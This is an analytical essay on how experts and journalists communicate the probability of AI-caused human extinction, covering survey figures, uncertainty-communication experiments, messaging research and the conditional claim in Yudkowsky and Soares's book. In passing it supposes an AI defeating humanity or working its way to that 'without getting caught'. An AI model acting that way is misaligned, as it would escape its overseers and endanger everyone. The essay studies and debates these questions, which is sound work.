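The day after Coxon resigned, Axios explained P(doom). It described the odds as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", and gave estimates from Hubinger, Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%. It said AI's most influential figures had held such views for years. It gave no estimate below 10% and named no expert who disagreed, such as LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton.

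Someone who read only this story would reasonably conclude that expert estimates start at about 10%. In the 2023 survey the median answer was about 5%, and the median superforecaster's was far lower. One sentence with those two figures would have corrected the impression without making the warnings seem less serious.

Two weeks later, the Associated Press published a guide to doomsday scenarios, which ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity* (2026). Its fourth paragraph quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He calls the arguments "sci-fi" and suggests that AI companies find them useful for recruiting. Readers therefore learn early that informed people disagree, and that one of the skeptics advises OpenAI.

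Readers learn less about his reasons, because his quoted remarks are mostly about why people find the arguments attractive, which doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. The story gives a better reason, one that other experts can check or dispute, when it reports on work by RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards, but that this could change if AI became part of launch decisions.

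One of the RAND researchers explained in Scientific American that the team had asked only whether AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would try. They found that it would be very hard but not completely impossible. A reporter who presented this as an estimate of the overall risk would be making much the same mistake as Harris, because the finding covers only one step in the argument.

The agency's first story on the resignation, two weeks earlier, had also quoted no dissenting expert. But Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that "some" people working on AI held the belief, which removed the false consensus implied by Coxon's phrase "the people building AI".

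### Belief and plausibility

Even a reporter who lists every expert's probability estimate may leave out how much each expert knows. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for a probability and also how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

He explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star?

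One side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Two sides definitely have no star, so the evidence against a star is 2/6. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 4/6, which he calls plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen. If you had to give one probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

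For AI, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and "don't know". Belief is the share for a catastrophe, and plausibility is that share plus "don't know". Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. Here are four of his examples, in percentages.

| Expert | For | Against | Don't know | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
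|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 99.8 | 0.05 | 99.85 | 25 |
| D | 0.05 | 49.95 | 50 | 0.05 | 50.05 | 0.1 |

A and B would both tell a reporter "25%", but A claims to understand the matter thoroughly, like someone who has seen every side of a die, while B admits to knowing almost nothing. B's 25% is 0.1% divided by 0.4%, so it rests on very little evidence, and a little more would change it a lot. If the evidence for a catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, B's probability would jump to 40%, while the plausibility would stay at 99.7%.

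C and D see exactly the same amount of evidence for a catastrophe, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250, like those of the two groups at the start of the adversarial collaboration. They disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Nobody asked the real participants these questions, so we can't know whether they resembled C and D. If they did, a reporter who wanted to explain the dispute should have asked the sceptics why they felt safe, rather than asking the other side why they were afraid.

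The method can give very different results when experts' beliefs are combined. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer means "don't know", their combined belief is 32%, because each expert counts as independent evidence for a catastrophe and neither counts against it. If the rest means "no catastrophe", one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2%, because most of each expert's belief now counts against a catastrophe. Both calculations also assume that the experts have separate evidence, which is doubtful in a field where people read the same papers. Lohn acknowledges that his tools can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities.

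The word "plausible" is a problem because it ordinarily describes a claim that people might well believe, while Lohn uses it for one that the evidence hasn't ruled out. A headline saying that an expert finds human extinction 99.7% plausible would be technically correct and would terrify people, although that expert has almost no evidence that it will happen. Lohn's two extra questions avoid this problem, and a reporter could put them to Hubinger or LeCun in plain words.

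### How official assessments do it

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already uses separate scales for how likely something is and how well scientists understand it. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", and authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. When they can't justify a probability, they can state their confidence alone.

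The confidence scale would suit AI well. There is little direct evidence and experts are far apart, so almost any statement about extinction would be marked low confidence, and readers would see that immediately. The likelihood scale would work less well because it counts both a 20% chance and a 0.12% chance as "unlikely". Both sides of the collaboration could therefore sign a statement that an AI catastrophe by 2100 is unlikely. Most readers would find that reassuring, which would horrify the people who gave 20%. A scale for outcomes this bad needs to distinguish a one-in-five chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance.

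The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs it, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The report describes the disagreement in words and gives no combined probability of extinction. It explains that some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm would be.

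That avoids both false consensus and a meaningless average. But readers can't tell how many experts hold each view, or how far apart the views are. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both think it likely enough to deserve attention, so the wording puts them on the same side even though their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

### The case against using the numbers at all

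Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on these probabilities, however carefully anyone reports them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past events, but there are none. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because scientists can use thousands of small impacts to calculate how often large ones happen, then estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. No such theory exists for how people will build and govern AI. That leaves personal judgement, which some critics call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

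They argue that a good track record doesn't justify relying on personal judgement, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under one standard scoring method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better. By the same reasoning, superforecasters' excellent records on world events can't show whether their 0.38% estimate for extinction should have been a hundredth of that.

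Their main concern is political. A state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a number given without a method doesn't count as one. They would rather governments chose policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They ask forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers, not to stop publishing them.

Much of this is convincing, especially on track records, but it supports a narrower conclusion than some readers may draw. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but put the reasons they might underestimate it in a footnote. They explain that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. This position about who has to justify what isn't evidence that the risk is low.

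They also make their own forecast that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it either. The reader also asked why policies should have to make sense if the risk is negligible but need not if it is high.

Governments have to guess at the danger anyway, as AI Impacts argues, and nobody can see the guess unless it is stated as a number. For example, a proposed law might cost $50 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, a low figure by the standards of rich countries, the law is worth its cost when the chance of extinction is above about 0.006%. A government that accepts those assumptions but rejects the law as too expensive is acting as if the risk is smaller than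 that, even if it has never stated a probability.

The example also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations. With so many lives at stake, the law is easily justified whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%, so the experts' disagreement makes no difference to the decision. The result depends almost entirely on the claim that the law would cut the risk by a tenth, which is also a guess and gets far less public attention than P(doom). If the law would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, a higher chance of extinction is a stronger reason to reject it.

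## What do people take away when experts admit uncertainty?

Many scientists and journalists fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Experiments suggest that giving a range of numbers reduces trust only slightly or not at all, while saying vaguely that a figure is uncertain reduces it more. The effects of disagreement among experts are less clear, and experts disagree a great deal about AI risk.

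### Ranges and vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments, which tested 4,249 people online. Some read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the figure with a warning that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

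Across four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague warning lowered it by 0.55. If you picked at random one person who saw the plain figure and one who saw the range, the first would trust the number more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range made no difference. For the vague warning, it would be about 65%. The warning also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly changed it.

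The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed that the figure was uncertain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" made no clear difference, probably because readers barely noticed it.

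People should rely less on an uncertain number, so some loss of trust is reasonable. The greater worry is that they may not notice how uncertain it is. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of the range around a number made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. If people treat AI forecasts the same way, a range from 0.12% to 20% may seem about as uncertain as one from 9% to 11%. The researchers suspect that their participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide. A reporter could provide that context by pointing out that the top of the AI range is more than 150 times the bottom.

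Statisticians can measure unemployment, but not the chance of extinction. A
study by Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, is a little closer to the AI case. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers told people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Among 10,519 participants, adding the range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source.

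They also ran a study of 2,309 people in Britain. About half read a forecast that some 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and the rest read an estimate for the week just past. Some people in each half also saw a range, which for the forecast ran from 371 to 1,081, and others saw a vague warning. The range didn't significantly reduce trust in the numbers or in the people who produced them, and the vague warning reduced trust only in the numbers. These effects didn't differ significantly between the forecast and the estimate. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally.

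AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers "is fine" when talking to the public. That is reasonable for most statistics, but people can check the models behind a one-week forecast of deaths the following week. Nobody has tested whether a range is as harmless when it runs from negligible to terrifying and can't be checked.

### What "unlikely" means to a reader

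Forecasters who avoid numbers risk being misunderstood, because people disagree about what words like "likely" mean. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the IPCC's climate reports that used the panel's likelihood scale. People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers put the numerical range next to the word, the answers moved closer to the intended meaning.

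When people interpret a stated likelihood as closer to 50% than the speaker meant, near-certain events sound more doubtful and rare events sound more common. So someone who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning one chance in a thousand, may frighten people more than intended, and someone who calls it "very likely" may frighten them less than intended.

### When the experts disagree

Uncertainty can come from imprecise measurement, from gaps in knowledge, or from experts contradicting each other. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty they tested. They report that ranges and probabilities never reduced a message's credibility or people's belief in it. Disagreement among experts never increased either, and it produced most of the harmful effects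 in the review.

The pattern has some exceptions. The review's table of results includes a study of chemical hazards in which ranges made a source seem more trustworthy but less expert. In another study, on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of the science. The review also counts significant results without measuring their average size, and many of the samples were small.

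Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) later measured how much expressing uncertainty affects audiences in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, which combined the results of 43 articles. Disagreement made people's attitudes to the message slightly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations, but didn't significantly reduce credibility. Numerical uncertainty had almost the same effect on attitudes, 0.15, although that figure is based on only three results. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, by 0.09.

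These effects are tiny, and they are averages across studies that measured different things. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. An average can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

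It is hard to say which of these findings applies to AI. A range from 0.12% to 20% describes two groups of experts who each think the other is badly wrong, but it looks like a margin of error, which people tolerate well. A reporter who gives the range without explaining this may keep readers' trust by hiding the disagreement, which is the kind of uncertainty readers like least.

### One expert from each side

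Reporters usually convey disagreement by quoting someone from each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) tested whether this misleads people who also know how many experts hold each view.

One experiment used the opinions of a panel of economists convened by the University of Chicago, who agreed on some questions and were divided on others. All participants saw a full count of the panel's opinions, and some also read comments from two economists, one on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling which questions the economists agreed on. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

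Adding a survey result may not be enough to correct a lopsided debate. A story could accurately report that only 9% of researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the chance of disaster at 50% or more, but if it then quoted one researcher who expects disaster and one who doesn't, many readers would probably remember an even split.

Northwestern University reports that participants in a study of climate coverage gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broad consensus among experts. Reporters covering AI can't copy this directly, because experts don't agree on the size of the risk. But they could emphasise narrower points that most researchers agree on, such as that the chance of an extremely bad outcome isn't zero.

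### An evening at Harvard

Few studies have measured how people respond to arguments about human extinction from AI. One took place at a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

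About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. Half of them worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

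Newcomers moved most.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had never heard the arguments.) The last row tells us very little, because the 20% is two people.

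Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are thousands of times more likely if the audience tended to move upwards than if people were as likely to move down as up. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show what caused the change. There was no control group, such as people who heard a different talk or an equally polished sceptic. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody asked them again a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

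The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. The results may be a poor guide to how the other students would have reacted.

On a five-point scale, people's average confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.3, and by 0.8 among those who knew only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But a persuasive talk would make newcomers more confident whether its conclusion was right or wrong. Experts have argued about this question for years without settling it, so beginners who become much surer of their answers after an hour may have learned the arguments but not how disputed they are.

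### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Other critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes tested whether worry about AI catastrophe reduces worry about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who encountered stories about extinction became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. So one worry doesn't seem to reduce the other, at least in an experiment.

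Governments and newspapers could still be distracted even if individuals aren't, because a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a research funder has a limited budget. One version of the distraction argument is that extinction talk creates hype, which brings in investment and pushes present harms aside. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step and offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT made people excited about AI and that excitement led to both the investment and the fear of extinction.

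### Does it move people to act?

People who take the risk seriously have a different worry, that these warnings don't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want stronger AI regulation, partly to prevent extinction, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead.

They give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has directly tested them on AI.

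Its main new evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

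This is decent evidence that Americans found those three extinction messages less compelling than the others, but weaker evidence that extinction messages fail. The method only ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them would have persuaded people to sign. Participants also only reported what would persuade them, and nobody checked whether they acted. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which suggests that reluctance to think about death doesn't fully explain the result.

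The paper also cites Google search data, which showed little interest in "AI extinction" but a surge of interest in "AI suicide" after news reports about a teenager's death. The data end in September 2025, a year before Coxon's post passed 110 million views. His post shows that a warning of extinction can get enormous attention, although people who see it may not act on it.

Even if the advice is right about what works, a message can work without being honest. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists helping people understand a risk and getting them to change their behaviour as separate purposes. It calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal and suggests informing them in order to steer them towards certain careers. A campaigner who wants people to understand the risk has to include the sceptics' estimates,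 but one who wants them to change careers has a reason to leave those estimates out, since someone who hears 0.12% may decide not to change jobs.

Campaigners can talk about jobs honestly. AI may well threaten jobs, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that rules prompted by present harms, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, could also reduce catastrophic risks. But a campaigner who mainly fears extinction and mentions only jobs gives a false impression of their motives. Coxon accused executives of doing much the same when they choose their words to sound sensible.

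The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* tries to avoid this conflict. It recommends starting with real incidents and then explaining why more capable systems could be far more dangerous. It also advises speakers to avoid hyperbole, admit uncertainty, and offer some hope so that listeners don't despair. Nobody has yet tested whether this kind of warning persuades more people than a blunt one. The trust experiments give some reason to think that admitting uncertainty wouldn't make the warning much less persuasive, provided the speaker uses numbers to say how uncertain they are.

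## How does "AI will kill everyone" differ from "if it is built, everyone dies"?

People who give careful numbers can still mislead their audience by leaving out a condition. "AI will kill everyone" is an unconditional forecast, while "if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies" is conditional. Someone can be nearly certain of the second and still doubt the first, because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

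### Two ways to reach 45%

A formula connects the two kinds of forecast. The chance of an AI catastrophe equals the chance that somebody builds superintelligence times the chance of a catastrophe if they do, plus the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by some other path. With B for building it and C for the catastrophe:

P(C) = P(B) × P(C | B) + P(C and not B)

The vertical line means "given", so P(C | B) is the conditional forecast and P(C) is the unconditional one. The last term covers catastrophes without superintelligence, such as a pandemic that a terrorist engineers with help from a weaker AI model.

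Suppose one forecaster, Ana, sees a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do. Another, Ben, puts those chances at 90% and 50%. Leaving aside the last term for now, both have a P(doom) of 45%. Now suppose a treaty cuts the chance that somebody builds it to 20%.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody builds it | 50% | 90% |
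| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of catastrophe after the treaty | 18% | 10% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 27 | 35 |

The treaty lowers Ben's risk more, even though he thinks superintelligence is less dangerous than Ana does, because he was so sure that somebody would build it. For the same reason, he may doubt that any treaty could achieve that much. A treaty that took only 30 percentage points off each forecaster's estimate of the chance that it is built would still lower Ana's risk by 27 points, but Ben's by only 15. A safety method that took 40 points off the chance of catastrophe after building would lower Ana's risk by 20 points and Ben's by 36. If those were the only options, Ana should campaign for the treaty and Ben should fund safety research, even though their overall forecasts are the same.

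If a world without superintelligence still has a 5% chance of some other AI catastrophe, the last term adds 4 points (80% of 5%) to each forecast after the treaty, bringing them to 22% and 14%.

Public arguments often mix up the two factors. Newport wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". That is a claim about P(B), the probability that it is built, and it doesn't contradict the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. A reporter could ask Newport what would happen if the companies did build it, and ask Soares how likely they are to succeed in building it.

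Yudkowsky dislikes P(doom) partly for this reason. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a probability that depends on what people do. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One reader objected that policies only change the chance of extinction, so it is unclear whether he wants to reduce it to 10%, 1% or zero.

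The post recommends asking for two numbers, one for the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and one for the risk all things considered. Another reader predicted that people would repeatedly quote the conditional number and others would mistake it for a forecast of what will happen. That is a real danger, but a single number is worse if people can't tell which risk it measures, and speakers often leave it unclear whether they are assuming the AI will be built.

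### What the book's title means

The best-known conditional forecast is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a sentence from the book that Lawfare quotes in full, they predict that everyone will die if any organisation in any country builds a superintelligence using anything like "current techniques" and today's knowledge of AI.

"Anyone" implies that even a responsible company could not build it safely with today's knowledge. It also explains why the authors want a worldwide ban, since a ban in one country would leave everyone elsewhere free to build it.

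"It" is harder to define. *The title is reasonable*, a blog post defending the book, defines "it" as AI smart enough to confidently defeat humanity, or strategic enough to work its way up to that without getting caught. This is narrower than the usual definition of superintelligence, since an AI could beat the best human at virtually every intellectual task and still be unable to defeat eight billion people who control its power supply. Under the narrower definition, building "it" is more likely to kill everyone, but such an AI is also less likely to be built. Sceptics who doubt that any AI could defeat humanity might therefore accept the book's title but think the AI it describes is imaginary.

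The limit to current techniques narrows the claim even more. The post takes it to mean training that grows a system whose abilities and behaviour developers can't predict with reasonable confidence, though it acknowledges that the book is slightly unclear on this. The post accepts that someone who expects researchers to learn to make such predictions before superintelligence arrives can be fairly optimistic about the future without disagreeing with the book's main claim.

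The authors also don't mean "dies" as a certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an answer on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but this isn't the moment to mention it. The authors do think death is overwhelmingly likely, and whether the evidence supports that much confidence is a separate question.

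People shout at a friend who is about to drink poison because the friend can still put it down. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Konstantinou's review of the book, quotes the authors on their fictional story of an AI that wipes out humanity. They write that only its ending is a prediction, and "that prediction only holds if a story like it is allowed to begin". The publisher's description on Apple Books also warns of extinction but adds that "it's not too late to change course".

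Companies may find stopping harder than the friend does, because they don't know where the danger begins. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes the book's image of AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top, so the companies can't safely agree to stop just below it.

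The title alone doesn't establish that governments should ban the research. *The title is reasonable* treats "Shut It Down" as a second thesis, which people can reject while accepting the title. They might think that somewhat better AI models would help researchers solve alignment first. People can also support a ban without accepting the title, since a 20% chance of everyone dying would be reason enough for many of them. Konstantinou, who doesn't share the authors' certainty, suggests we may want to follow their advice anyway.

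### How the condition got lost

Reviewers have attributed versions of three claims to the book, each going further than the one before. The first is that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. The second is that everyone will die unless governments stop the companies. The third is that everyone will die whatever happens.

Some sources kept the condition. *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, quotes the authors' sentence, as does Lawfare. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sensibly shortened it, saying that we will all die if tech companies "succeed at their current plans". *Book Review*, on the forum LessWrong, adds the missing words to the title in square brackets, which is ugly but takes only one line.

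The Spectator's *The end is nigh* claims that "unless current AI development is stopped, and fast, it will kill us all". Changing "if" to "unless" adds a prediction that somebody will build superintelligence if nobody prevents it. The sentence also covers AI development in general, whereas the book is hopeful about narrow AI for medical research. The authors make a similar leap on their website, where they write that our loved ones will very probably die "if the international community doesn't intervene". They may be right, but this claim needs evidence that the companies will succeed in building superintelligence, as well as evidence about what it would do.

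Konstantinou keeps the "if" but adds that death will come "soon". According to *The title is reasonable*, the book makes no confident claim about when superintelligence will arrive.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* drops the condition. It says the authors believe research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. A few paragraphs later, it describes their plan for an international ban, including a limit on how many advanced chips a person may own without oversight. People who thought superintelligence was inevitable would have no reason to propose a ban.

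Yudkowsky's and Soares's probabilities have the same problem. Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them above 95%, but doesn't explain whether these figures assume that somebody builds superintelligence. If they don't, Yudkowsky must think a ban has almost no chance of working. If they do, the figures are compatible with much lower unconditional forecasts. For example, a 95% chance of extinction if superintelligence is built, combined with an 11% chance that anybody builds it in the next ten years, gives an unconditional forecast of just over 10%. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" would then be consistent with near-total agreement with the book.

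A speaker can restore the condition in a few seconds. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all if we built it, he said yes, if we build it with anything like modern methods and our current understanding.

Reporters sometimes make the opposite mistake and add a condition. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave Hubinger's figure without one, as he had. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, wrote that the danger exists "without proper safeguards". The added condition probably makes the forecast milder. If Hubinger's figure is unconditional, it already allows for the chance that people develop proper safeguards. If that chance were one half, and safeguards would remove the risk, an overall risk of 10% would mean a 20%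 risk without them.

### Conditions that go unsaid

Most forecasts of dangerous AI assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and many also assume that nobody discovers a much better way to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares state the second assumption when they limit their claim to present understanding, as Paul Christiano did in his warning about superintelligence.

Forecasters rarely say they are assuming no war, perhaps because it seems too obvious. An Astral Codex Ten reader, commenting on the scenario *AI 2027*, asked for "a stay of execution" if a nuclear war broke out before then. The reader thought its authors would all agree that such a war would delay events.

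The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has since given a good example of how to state a condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

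Those five words show that the forecast describes one possible course of events and that people could choose another. But they appear in the text, not in the title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". (An intelligence explosion is a period when AI rapidly improves AI.) Anyone who sees only the title gets an unconditional forecast.

A phrase like "substantial slowdown" is also clearer with a number. If companies paused for two months and the AI researcher arrived in early 2028, people could argue indefinitely about whether the condition had held.

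### Warnings that aim to be wrong

Right after giving their forecast, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They are asking people to make the forecast's assumption false. Forecasts that change what they predict are a familiar problem, and one that leads people to prevent the predicted event is called self-defeating.

Strictly, only an unconditional forecast can make itself false. Suppose a friend is about to drink poison and puts it down when warned. "You'll die if you drink that" is still true, but "you're about to die" turns out to be false, and the person who shouted it may look foolish even though the advice was excellent.

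Unconditional forecasters therefore have to allow for their own influence. Suppose Ana believes that publishing her warning has a one-in-four chance of bringing about the treaty, which would cut the risk from 45% to 18%. Her honest unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 18%, or about 38%. The more persuasive she expects to be, the lower the number she should give, but a lower number may persuade fewer people. She can avoid this problem by saying that the risk is 45% without the treaty and 18% with it. Governments can then also see what the treaty would achieve.

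Most forecasters have too little influence for this to matter. Those who do have influence may not get the effect they want, because people who hear that a technology could transform the world may decide to build it before someone else does. Konstantinou recounts that Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel then gave the company $2.25 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

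A forecaster whose prediction of disaster fails can claim that the warning worked only by showing that people did something that could have prevented the disaster, and that it was likely in the first place. If 2027 passes without a slowdown and without a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues' central expectation will have been wrong. But if governments impose a long pause in the spring, nobody will know whether the forecast was right.

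### A condition can protect a bad forecast

The book's claim is unusually hard to test. Its condition never holds if nobody builds superintelligence, and if somebody does and everyone dies, nobody is left to check. The claim would look wrong only if somebody built superintelligence with present methods and people survived. Even then, a defender could reply that the AI wasn't powerful enough to count as "it", or that the methods had changed too much to count as "current".

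*The title is reasonable* shows how easily this could happen. It lists several reasons for optimism, including better tools for understanding AI models and a shift to more predictable training, and explains that they don't contradict the book. That is a correct reading of the book's claim, but if a superintelligence arrived and did no harm, someone could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any failure of the forecast.

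*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint in its title, and the complaint is partly fair. Forecasters need the condition to say what they want people to avoid, and a claim can be true without being easy to test. But if the condition is vague, they can explain away a failed forecast by saying the condition wasn't met. The remedy is to settle the terms beforehand. For example, forecasters could name tasks that would show an AI is powerful enough to count as "it". They could define current techniques as any training after which developers still can't predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations, a definition that would apply as well in 2030 as it did in 2025. Scoring such a forecast is a larger problem, but nobody can begin until the forecaster has defined these terms.

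### When leaving it out misleads

Nobody can list every condition, and trying to would make a warning unreadable. Leaving out a condition is misleading if the condition would noticeably change the probability, or if the omission would hide something people could do about the danger.

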